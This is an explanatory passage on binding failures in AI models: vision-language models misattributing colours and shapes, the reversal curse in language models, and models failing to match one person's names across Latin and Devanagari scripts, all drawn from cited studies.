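The total records which features are present but not which belong together. OpenAI's CLIP, which turns a picture and a caption into one list of numbers each and compares the lists, comes close to having this problem. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP recognises single concepts reliably but struggles with their combinations, even though probes can often recover the objects from its lists. The paper attributes this to the complicated way CLIP combines features into objects. In its experiments, models trained from scratch on enough different combinations learned a simpler way, which also worked for objects they had never seen.

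In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, uses a separate code for each combination of colour and letter or reusable codes for each colour and each letter. They showed it one coloured letter at a time, in 81 positions, and averaged the hidden states for each combination. A red L should be moderately similar to a red T if the codes are reusable, but no more similar to it than to a blue H if they are separate. The measured similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern for reusable codes and 0.63 with the pattern for separate ones. The two patterns overlap because each combination is most similar to itself in both, so the gap between the correlations is more informative than either one alone. Two other open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

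### Feature triplets

If reusable codes cause the errors, pictures should be harder when their objects share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, measured this sharing by counting *feature triplets*, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two are green and the last two are triangles. The expected error for this triplet is reporting a yellow X.

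If no two objects in a picture are identical, its triplets can be counted by multiplying, for each object, the number of others that share its colour by the number that share its shape, then adding up the results. Nine objects that combine three colours with three shapes give 2 × 2 for each object, or 36 triplets. Nine objects that all differ in colour and shape give none. An error is still possible without a triplet, as with the red square and the blue circle, so the claim is only that triplets make errors more likely.

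Campbell and colleagues asked four models of the time, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes. They scored each list by the number of changes needed to make it correct. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. Four image generators asked to draw described scenes showed the same pattern. But the researchers varied the number of triplets by changing how many different colours and shapes a scene contained. Scenes with more triplets therefore also had less variety, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

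A search task gives clearer evidence that the number of objects only partly explains the errors. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, the same four models found it every time, however many shapes there were. But when the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and much less often as the number grew. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found a similar rise in errors for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet.

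Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same pictures to 1,250 people and to three small Google models that answered without written reasoning, and always asked whether the picture contained a plain yellow square (or, in three-dimensional scenes, a cube). Across 18 kinds of display, people and models mostly found the same ones hard, with a correlation of 0.82 between their error rates. But when the researchers added blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares, the models did worse and people did not. This difference fits the idea of triplets well. Blue circles have nothing in common with the target, but a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square form a triplet that suggests a false yellow square. In those displays the models tended to answer that the target was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the models can't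 group similar objects together to reduce the number they have to search.

### Using places in the picture as an index

These experiments show when models fail. To find out how they bind features when they succeed, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked inside Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier version of the Alibaba model. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and the model had to describe the last one. It seems to do this in three steps:

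1. At the words of the caption, it matches each description to the picture and picks up the place of the object described.
2. At the last word, a group of attention heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, works out the place of the object that the caption has left out.
3. A second group of heads, mostly in layers 21 to 27, attends to the patches at that place and retrieves the colour and shape.

Assouel and colleagues call the marker for a place a *position ID*. It has the same function as the matching markers that language models add to the two members of a pair in a text, but it refers to a location in the picture.

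Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers used a picture of two objects and copied in the output of the heads at the last word from a run in which the objects had traded places. This made the model more likely to give the colour of the object that the caption had already described. In the second, they asked for the colour of one of four shapes after swapping the position IDs of two of them, using the average difference between the two places. When they made the swap in the layers that contain the second group of heads, the model made a binding error in 93 to 99% of cases, giving the other object's colour.

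They then looked at errors that arise without any interference. The position information in the hidden states was weaker for pictures whose objects share features. To test whether this caused the errors, they replaced the layer 18 hidden state at the last word with an average from other pictures. These pictures had more distinct objects, and the missing object was in the same place. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

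| Grid of objects | More distinct features | Many shared features | Many shared features, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the accuracy lost to shared features, so weak position IDs cause a good part of the errors. The other half could come from the matching in the first step, which the replacement at the last word doesn't repair directly. The model also struggled with the 4 × 4 grid when the features were more distinct, so something other than sharing must limit it there. The researchers studied only one model, and they don't know why shared features weaken its position IDs.

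### How much of the pairing a network holds

A model may bind features wrongly because its image-processing part has lost the pairing, or because later steps fail to retrieve it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, offer a way to measure the first possibility. They define *binding information* as the amount that a network's hidden states reveal about which objects, meaning which combinations of features, are in a picture:

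I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O is the list of objects present and Z is the hidden states. H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states are known. If a picture is equally likely to contain a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle, H(O) is one bit. Hidden states that record only the four features leave both possibilities open, so they hold zero bits of binding information, while hidden states that also record the pairing hold one bit.

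Huang and colleagues applied this to DINOv2-Large, a vision network from Meta, using pictures that each contained 18 of 64 possible coloured shapes. The uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits. The network produces one token that summarises the whole picture and one for each patch. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary token. A probe that could attend to particular places recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch tokens. Since an imperfect probe can only underestimate the information, the 92.2% figure is good evidence that the patches preserve nearly all of the pairing.

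The type of probe also mattered. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, recovered 14.3% from the summary token, and almost all of that could be explained by which features were present. A probe that could also multiply pairs of numbers recovered 44.9%. This fits the sum above, because multiplying "red" and "square" can preserve the pairing that adding them loses.

Vision-language models usually receive all the patch tokens, so the result suggests that many of their binding errors arise later, when the model has to select the right patch. That would agree with Assouel and colleagues' findings on position IDs, but it is an inference from one vision network to other models. Huang and colleagues also add the usual caution about probes.

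### Pointing at one object at a time

Treisman and Gelade's theory suggests that dealing with the objects separately could prevent these errors. Campbell and colleagues tried the simplest version by cutting up the picture. GPT-4V identified all the features of a set of shapes in 85% of cases when the shapes were all in one image, and in every case when each pair had its own image. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) keeps the picture whole but adds visual structure to it, which raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a search through three-dimensional scenes from 0.80 to 0.86.

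Haputhanthri and colleagues tested a method that changes the model's training rather than the picture. They first checked where Qwen2.5-VL-7B attends when it searches 50 coloured letters for one target. A third of the other letters shared the target's colour, a third shared its shape and a third shared neither. The model attended mostly to letters that shared a feature with the target, as one would expect if the reusable codes interfere with each other. The researchers then trained it to *point*, or write down each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before answering. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to answer straight away.

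Both versions learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the researchers added more copies of the target, which should make the task easier, only the pointing version still did well. The version that answered at once had apparently learned some regularity of the training pictures. After training on counting with up to ten objects, the pointing version could also count 11 to 15, while the other version's accuracy fell to zero on larger numbers. Training also left the pointing version attending much less to the similar letters and more to the target.

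Pointing seems to do more than give the model extra tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. The researchers trained further models to write dots in place of the coordinates, or to write each description before its coordinates, and these did worse. The best order was a coordinate followed immediately by the description, which suggests that the coordinate directs the model to a place, where it then reads the features. With photographs the benefit was smaller, and both versions struggled even with numbers of objects that they had trained on. The method also needs training examples with the coordinates written out for each task, which the researchers doubt is practical for a wide range of tasks.

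A more common approach is to train models on wrong answers that are nearly right. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, trained three small models to prefer the right answer over wrong ones that differed from it in one detail. For a question about an object's colour, one wrong option was the colour of another object in the picture. Accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations rose by 3 to 23 percentage points, but only one of the three models improved significantly on a mixed set of the kinds of questions they had trained for, including questions about colour.

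### Prevention or self-correction

Pointing, or looking at objects one at a time, prevents mistakes rather than correcting them, because the model reads each object's features separately from the start.

The list of coordinates makes errors easier to trace. If an entry gives a place, the letter F and the colour grey, a person or a second program can check that place in the picture. The model could also look again, since the picture, like the text about the boxes, is still in its input, but something has to prompt it to. Assouel and colleagues could repair their model's errors because they already knew the missing object's location, information the model lacked.

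An experiment by Haputhanthri and colleagues comes closer to the question. They studied Molmo, an open model trained to point, and redirected its attention while it was counting. When they sent it back to an object it had already counted, it still continued with the objects it hadn't yet counted. When they sent it ahead, it carried on from the later object and left out the ones in between, so the model keeps track of how far it has got but doesn't check whether it has skipped anything.

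### Frontier models in 2026

The best models now do well on the plain version of the task. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested whether models could find a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o and OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini were right about half the time, no better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right 98% of the time. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each letter added to the display, as if it were checking the letters one by one. Claude typically used only about five tokens in total, so a model can reach this accuracy without any visible search. However, on a test with bars instead of letters, Claude reported a tilted bar about half the time when all the bars were vertical.

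Models still make mistakes on harder pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that people answer easily, leaving out those that models already answered reliably. Even with three attempts at each question, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered only 65.4% of the questions on colour and 27.5% of those on counting. Because of this selection, the scores reflect the models' weak points rather than their usual performance.

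*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also started from questions that some model had got wrong. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, a binding task much like the ones with coloured shapes. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test required 16 correct answers in a row, with four attempts at each of four versions of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test on 90% of the vision questions, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it on 62%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a wrong count. Both benchmarks mix binding errors with other failures, such as misjudging a colour in odd lighting, so neither gives a rate of binding errors.

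Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on the 16-answer test from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. This is consistent with the results on pointing, because a model can write a long chain of reasoning without going back to each object in the picture.

Kelly and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether models detect these mistakes. Wrong answers expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not examine how often correct answers express doubt, so a model that hedges more may only be more cautious in general.

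## Reversed facts: one person stored as two, and two people mixed in training

In the tasks with boxes and pictures, everything the model needs is in its input. A language model's information about a real person often comes from its training text instead, which affects its answers only through the model's weights. The model may be able to recall a fact learned this way in only one direction. After training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", it may complete "Tom Smith's wife is" correctly but fail to complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Researchers call this the *reversal curse*.

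Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities and *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on facts about them. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it scored 0% on the same kind of question and gave the right name no more probability than a random one. The training data also included other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed, but this didn't help.

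The same researchers asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

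### Newer models, and facts in the prompt

Newer models still fail to reverse a fact they have learned in only one order. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities. When the model did not write out its reasoning, it could not name the celebrities from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts at each question.

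Models do far better on reversed facts when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on reversed facts was near zero after fine-tuning and nearly perfect when the prompt contained the whole training set. With lists and boxes, attention could look back at the relevant sentence, but when a fact is stored only in the weights, the input contains no such sentence.

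The gap is now much smaller for real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question was the entity that came second in the article, and the answer to a reverse question was the one that came first. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it could reproduce when given the original passage. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Many of these facts probably appear on the web in both orders, so this test is less strict than one with invented celebrities. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

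Chaudhry and colleagues trained their model to reason before answering, and it learned to guess a name, recall that person's description and compare it with the question. When asked for a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it first rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others. Each check uses the fact in the direction the model learned it, so the model never has to reverse it. The method fails if the right name never comes up or the model misremembers a description, and accuracy on a single attempt stayed low.

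Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But if the options for Mary Stone's husband include Tom Smith, a model could pick him by recalling that his wife is Mary Stone, so the result doesn't show that it can recall Tom from Mary's name.

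### One person in two places

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose two causes, which they call *inconsistency* and *entanglement*.

Inconsistency means that a model represents the same person differently when it reads their name and when it predicts it. When a model reads "Mary Stone's husband is", its lower layers combine the parts of her name into a hidden state that stands for her. When it reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its upper layers have to predict her name. Ordinary training rewards the model for producing the right next word, but doesn't require these two representations of Mary Stone to match. The model may therefore be unable to use what it learned through one representation when it relies on the other.

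This amounts to a split error, with one file for Mary as the subject of a sentence and another for Mary as the answer.

### How learning about one person changes another

Entanglement concerns people whose names overlap, such as Tom Smith and Tom Reed. Wang and Sun consider the layer that completes a person's hidden state. Each unit i in it responds to the first name with strength α_i and to the second with strength β_i, and contributes a vector of weights v_i in proportion. The effect of one training step follows in four stages:

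1. The two hidden states are a = Σ α_i v_i for Tom Smith and b = Σ β_i v_i for Tom Reed.
2. The *gradient* ∂L/∂a is the direction in which changing a would increase the error L fastest, so a should move the opposite way. Training can't change a directly, however. It can only change the weights, and v_i contributes to both people: ∂L/∂v_i = α_i ∂L/∂a + β_i ∂L/∂b.
3. A training step of size η changes each v_i by −η ∂L/∂v_i.
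4. Adding up these changes in proportion to α_i gives the change in Tom Smith's hidden state:

change in a = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here ‖α‖² is the sum of the squares α_i², and α·β is the sum of the products α_i β_i, which measures how much the two names activate the same units.

Suppose three units respond to "Smith", "Tom" and "Reed" respectively. Then α = (1,1,0) for Tom Smith and β = (0,1,1) for Tom Reed, so ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1. Tom Smith's hidden state a changes by −2η ∂L/∂a − η ∂L/∂b, so Tom Reed's gradient has half the weight of Tom Smith's own. If the training text is only about Tom Reed, the first term is zero, but Tom Smith's hidden state still moves half as far as Tom Reed's.

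If the names activate no units in common, α·β is zero and training on one person doesn't interfere with the other. If the names are identical and no context distinguishes the people, as when only "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, α equals β and both hidden states change in the same way.

The derivation assumes the responses α and β are fixed and omits the connections that carry information around the layer. It shows that such mixing should happen, but not how strong it is in a full-sized model.

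Entanglement amounts to a merge error, though usually a partial one, because the two Toms still have different hidden states. As with the merged customer record, the weights for "Tom" don't show which part of the change came from which man.

### Testing the two causes

Wang and Sun first removed both problems. They gave each entity its own *embedding*, a list of numbers that the network learns for it, and used that embedding whether the entity was the subject or the answer. Small transformers learned some pairs of facts in both directions and other pairs in only one, and were then tested on reversing the second group. Their *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of a score that is 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 when it ranks it second and so on, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. These are the best results reached at any point in training, so they are slightly inflated, but they show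 that transformers can learn to reverse facts.

Next, the researchers gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and surname, and ten entities shared each part. Standard transformers trained to predict the names now got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, at every depth the researchers tried.

To deal with inconsistency, they changed what the model predicts. In *concept-level prediction*, the lower layers turn every name into a hidden state, and the upper layers have to predict the hidden state of the answer instead of the words of its name. The Mary Stone that the model predicts therefore has to match the one it reads about. With this change the models could reverse facts again, but less well as they became deeper:

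| Upper layers for each lower layer | 1 lower layer | 2 lower layers | 3 lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Wang and Sun attribute the decline to entanglement, which should build up from layer to layer. Depth alone doesn't explain it, because models with 1 to 18 layers all scored about 0.95 on the same number of entities when each entity had its own embedding. Consistent with entanglement, scores fell as more entities shared each part of a name, and with 20 entities per part some of the deeper models scored almost zero.

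Making the layers wider, which gives names more room to activate different units, helped only a little. A *memory layer*, an extremely wide layer in which only a few units respond to any one name, so that α·β is close to zero, helped much more. The gain did not come from extra capacity, since the widened network had almost as many parameters in its lower layers as the memory layer did (61.1 million compared with 61.4 million). But a standard transformer with a memory layer and no concept-level prediction still could not reverse facts, so in these experiments reducing the mixing helped only once the split had been dealt with.

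Both remedies rely on things the researchers knew in advance. Concept-level prediction requires knowing where in the network the hidden state for a person is complete. The memory layer works because every name in the experiment belongs to exactly one entity. Wang and Sun warn that the layer would hinder learning if an entity had several aliases, and by the same reasoning it would give two people who share a name a single entry.

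Reversal also helps models do arithmetic with facts they have learned. If a model has learned that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can add the numbers to get 8, but it must then attach the 8 to Z before it can use Z in another sum. Wang and Sun trained a model with both remedies on networks of such facts, with up to about 6,500 facts per problem. It did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, which had all the facts in their prompts.

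### Explanations from the training process

Another explanation involves neither a split nor a merge. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed a one-layer transformer mathematically, extending an analysis by Zhu and colleagues. In this network, training on the sentence about Tom Smith strengthens the weight that leads from Tom to Mary. A question about Mary's husband depends on different weights, which lead from Mary to each of the men. Training on facts in only one direction leaves those weights equal, so every man gets the same score.

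In this analysis, reversal fails even though every entity has its own embedding. Wang and Sun's models succeeded under that condition, probably because they also saw many other facts in both directions during training. Ma and colleagues explain why a one-way fact doesn't produce its own reverse, while Wang and Sun try to explain why a model with ordinary names doesn't learn the reversal rule even when it sees plenty of examples, as was the case with GPT-3 in the original experiment.

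Ma and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to add sentences with no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", to the training data of a small Llama model. The model's accuracy on reversed facts rose from zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers and only 10% when they were three tokens long. This fits Wang and Sun's view that the problem arises when a network has to assemble a person from parts of a name, although a longer name also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

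Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They argue that the problem persists even with trillions of words of text because of Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. A rare fact may never appear in the other order. Training on reversed text, with the names kept intact, helped.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what training has to contain for models to reverse facts. They blanked out parts of sentences and trained models to fill them in. Accuracy on reversed facts ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the method and the dataset, when the blanks sometimes covered the entity that the reverse question would ask for, and was 0% in every case when they never did. The model seems to need practice at predicting Tom from a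 sentence about Mary. Practice at producing the name is not enough, since Chaudhry and colleagues had trained their model to produce the celebrities' names without any description and it still failed.

Such training improves the answers but may still leave one person stored as two. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and simple probes detected no distinctive link between them. The models seem to have stored two separate entries, though the probes could have missed a more complicated link.

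Reading from left to right can't be the whole cause either. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied a *diffusion* language model, which learns by filling in blanks and can use the words on both sides of each blank. After training on facts like "A's parent is B", it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time. But it scored only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same person as the first question in different words. So some of the apparent reversal problem must come from the change of wording.

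*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to Wang and Sun's result of 0.0%. Kim and colleagues trained standard transformers on invented families, leaving out who the mothers and fathers were in half of them. Some of the models worked out the missing parents almost perfectly from facts about sons and daughters, but only with strong *weight decay*, a setting that keeps weights small during training, and even then some runs failed. All the models with a weight decay below 1 failed. Wang and Sun used 0.25, so their standard transformers might have done better with a different setting. Members of Kim and colleagues' families also shared a family name, so the overlap between names pointed towards the right answer, whereas in Wang and Sun's experiment it was random.

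These experiments show that transformers can reverse facts. They also make it likely that overlapping names interfere with learning, at least in small networks. The evidence for inconsistency is less direct, because concept-level prediction makes the two Marys match but also changes the training goal. The experiments also don't show how much either cause contributes to the remaining gap in a model like GPT-5.

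### Correcting only half of a fact

The split also affects corrections to a model. If Tom Smith remarries, an engineer can adjust the model's weights so that it names his new wife. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that such an edit can succeed in one direction and leave the answer in the other unchanged. The model might still name Tom when asked who Mary Stone's husband is.

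Kim and colleagues tested this by giving women in their invented families new husbands. Nearly all the edits changed the fact they targeted. In a model that could reverse facts, answers about the new husband's wife and children usually changed to match, but in a model that couldn't, they almost never did. These were small networks trained on tidy family trees, and the researchers do not know whether large commercial models store facts in a way that would let a correction spread like this.

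## One person's name in two scripts: when a model has the answer but says no

A model that can't reverse a fact treats one person as two, depending on where the name comes in the sentence. A change of script can have the same effect. Subhas Chandra Bose, a leader of the Indian independence movement, is also known as Netaji, and Indian readers see both names in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. A language model can answer that two such names belong to one person when they are in Latin letters, but answer that they don't when they are in Devanagari.

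### How closely the mentions of one entity cluster

Within one script, language models group mentions by entity fairly well. Sakata and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all an entity's mentions to find its centre, then assigned each mention to the nearest centre. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9. For entities with several names, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 at the eighth and then declined, perhaps because the later layers are mainly used to predict the next word.

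Names that cluster badly also lead to inconsistent answers. The researchers gave Llama-2 7B sentences such as "X was founded in", replacing X with each of an organisation's names. On average, 71% of the answers matched the most common answer when the names looked alike, but only 39% did when the names looked very different. Each group had only 20 organisations, and the unusual names may also be rarer, so poor clustering may not be the only cause.

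In another experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state for a mention of an entity, such as San Francisco, into a question asking whether X refers to San Diego or San Francisco. With states from early layers, Llama-2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore use the information in these states, although it was only slightly more accurate for entities with better-separated states (a correlation of 0.18).

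All of these tests were in English. Sakata and colleagues note that "Tokyo" is the same city in any script, but they leave open whether a model's hidden states reflect that.

### The same question with the names in another script

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, used 601 pairs of names from the public database Wikidata. Each pair joins a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and Wikidata records both names in both scripts. For every true pair they made a false one using another person, nearly always one with the same occupation. For example, they paired Lady Gaga with Reese Witherspoon.

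The model sees both names and only has to answer yes or no, so it never has to recall or spell a name. The researchers varied the script of each name and kept the language of the question fixed. They used three wordings, and asked each question once with A meaning yes and once with A meaning no, so a model that always picks A gets exactly half the answers right. Llama-3.1-8B did this on some of the Marathi questions, and the researchers left those questions out of their analysis.

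Their first collection of names was seriously flawed because some entries had different names in the two scripts, such as "Pepe" in Latin letters and the footballer's full name, Kepler Laveran Lima Ferreira, in Devanagari. In all ten examples they list, the Latin name was more familiar, which would have exaggerated the effect of script. They rebuilt the collection and checked every pair by hand.

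The table shows how often five models accepted true and false pairs when both names were in the same script.

| Model | Language of question | True pairs accepted, Devanagari | True pairs accepted, Latin | False pairs accepted, Devanagari | False pairs accepted, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Marathi | 8.5% | 35.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 28.2% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
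| Gemma-2-2b | Marathi | 91.8% | 96.6% | 74.8% | 65.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 47.9% | 67.8% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | Marathi | 14.3% | 40.1% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Marathi | 75.2% | 82.0% | 34.4% | 26.1% |

Qwen makes split errors. It rejects most true pairs, especially in Devanagari, and rarely accepts a false one. Gemma makes merge errors, accepting most false pairs in either script. Sarvam-M, a model related to Mistral-Small and adapted to Indian languages, has a much smaller gap between scripts than Mistral-Small but accepts many more false pairs.

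One wording lowers all of Qwen's figures. When the Marathi question was whether one name is "another name of" the other, Qwen accepted only 9.8% of true pairs even in Latin script, compared with 44% and 52% for the other two wordings. The script gap appears with all three wordings.

Familiar spellings seem to improve Qwen's accuracy with names, while Latin letters and fewer tokens are not enough on their own. Qwen splits Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 5.7 for the Latin forms. To test whether this explains its lower accuracy in Devanagari, Gopal and colleagues converted the names to Latin letters with five automatic schemes. That reduced the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens but didn't reliably improve accuracy. The schemes produce spellings like "jorja iliyata" for George Eliot, and matched the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names. Using the usual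 spelling restored the accuracy Qwen had with Latin names. In Devanagari, Qwen accepted 9.4% of the true pairs for people of Indian origin, only slightly more than the 8.3% it accepted for everyone else.

### Ranking the pairs and placing the threshold

A model's acceptance rate depends both on how well it separates true pairs from false ones and on how readily it says yes. Before answering, the model gives one score to the letter that means yes and another to the letter that means no. Gopal and colleagues subtracted the no score from the yes score to get a *margin*, so a positive margin means yes. A model can give true pairs higher margins than false ones and still reject nearly every pair, because most of the margins are below zero.

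Suppose three true pairs have margins of −1, −2 and −5, and three false pairs have −4, −7 and −9. With the decision threshold at zero, the model rejects all six. But if each true pair is compared with each false pair, the true pair has the higher margin in eight of the nine comparisons. This share, 8/9 or about 0.89, is called the *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false pair, and about 0.5 for guessing. If the threshold moves to −3, the model accepts two true pairs and still rejects every false one. Adding 3 to every margin and leaving the threshold at zero has the same effect. Neither change affects the AUROC, because the order of the pairs stays the same.

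The Malayalam results are the clearest case of good ranking with a badly placed threshold. Malayalam is a southern Indian language with its own script, from a different family than Hindi and Marathi. When the question and both names were in Malayalam, Qwen accepted only 5.3% of 374 true pairs and rejected every false pair. Yet its AUROC was 0.925, meaning that a true pair had a higher margin than a false pair in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

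The ranking also gets worse, so the threshold is only part of the problem. With the same people's names in Latin letters, Qwen's AUROC under Malayalam questions was 0.990, and it accepted 48.8% of true pairs. Malayalam script lowered the AUROC by 0.065, while Devanagari lowered it by 0.045 for these people under Marathi questions. A program had transliterated 571 of the 760 Malayalam names, and although a Malayalam speaker approved them, some may be less familiar than the names in the Devanagari test. Gemma also separates true pairs from false ones less well in Devanagari. The table shows that it accepts more true pairs and fewer false ones in Latin letters, which a change of threshold alone couldn't produce.

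Mixing scripts can shift a model's threshold for saying yes without improving its ranking. When the question was in English, Qwen accepted 66.0% of true pairs with the first name in Latin script and the second in Devanagari, almost ten points more than with both in Latin script, but its ranking was no better.

To find out how much a better threshold would help, the researchers added one constant, chosen on a separate set of pairs, to all of Qwen's margins. They then tested it on 120 new pairs with both names in Devanagari, averaging the margins across the six versions of each Marathi question before deciding the answer. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of true pairs accepted and the share of false pairs rejected.

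| Method | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answers | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.525 |
| Margins plus a constant | 80.8% | 5.0% | 0.879 |
| Probe at the second name | 88.3% | 1.7% | 0.933 |

The constant closed 87% of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's, so for most of these pairs the useful information was already in the model's output scores.

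### What the probe found, and what spelling alone can do

The researchers trained their probes only on hidden states for names in Latin script, then tested them on names in Devanagari. A probe applied to the hidden state at the question mark accepted 79% of the true pairs that Qwen had accepted in Latin script but rejected in Devanagari. This could mean that the model has the information to identify these people but fails to use it.

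Gopal and colleagues found that similar spelling could explain much of this success. A small program that only compares the spelling of the two names, using features such as the number of shared characters, also reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933. Most true pairs look alike because they are longer and shorter forms of one name, while most false pairs look different.

They therefore rebuilt the false pairs to make the names more similar, and retrained both methods. The spelling program fell to 0.796 and the probe only to 0.908. The probe was right on 65% of the pairs that the spelling program got wrong. So the hidden states contain more than those five spelling features, though the extra information could be subtler spelling patterns or how familiar the names are. Close matches were available for only 144 of the 601 pairs, 25 of them in the test set.

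Pairs like Bose and Netaji, whose names have little in common, remain hard. The probe accepted only 39% of the 18 test pairs whose spellings differed greatly. On the 144 pairs with close matches, whose names are less alike than usual, Qwen's own AUROC was about 0.75 in Devanagari and 0.90 in Latin. For real aliases, the model seems to lose some of the information when the script changes, and adjusting the threshold can't restore it.

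### Changing the state at the second name

To find out where script affects the answer, Gopal and colleagues selected true pairs that Qwen consistently rejected in Devanagari but accepted with one or both names in Latin script. Only 12 test pairs qualified with Marathi questions, 15 with Hindi and 24 with English. The researchers then copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one.

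Copying the state at the second name raised the margin by 2.7 to 3.2 points, averaged over the middle layers. Copying the state at the first name did almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the two names, copying at the second position still had the effect. The second position is the first place where the network can compare both names, because attention reaches only backwards. The effect was strongest at layers 15 to 17 of 28. From layer 18 onwards it nearly vanished, and copying the state at the question mark began to raise the margin instead.

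Copying the states at a single layer rarely changed the answer. Copying them at both names and the question mark throughout layers 12 to 17 changed it to yes for 50% of the Marathi pairs, 60% of the Hindi and 71% of the English. The answers on the matching false pairs stayed correct.

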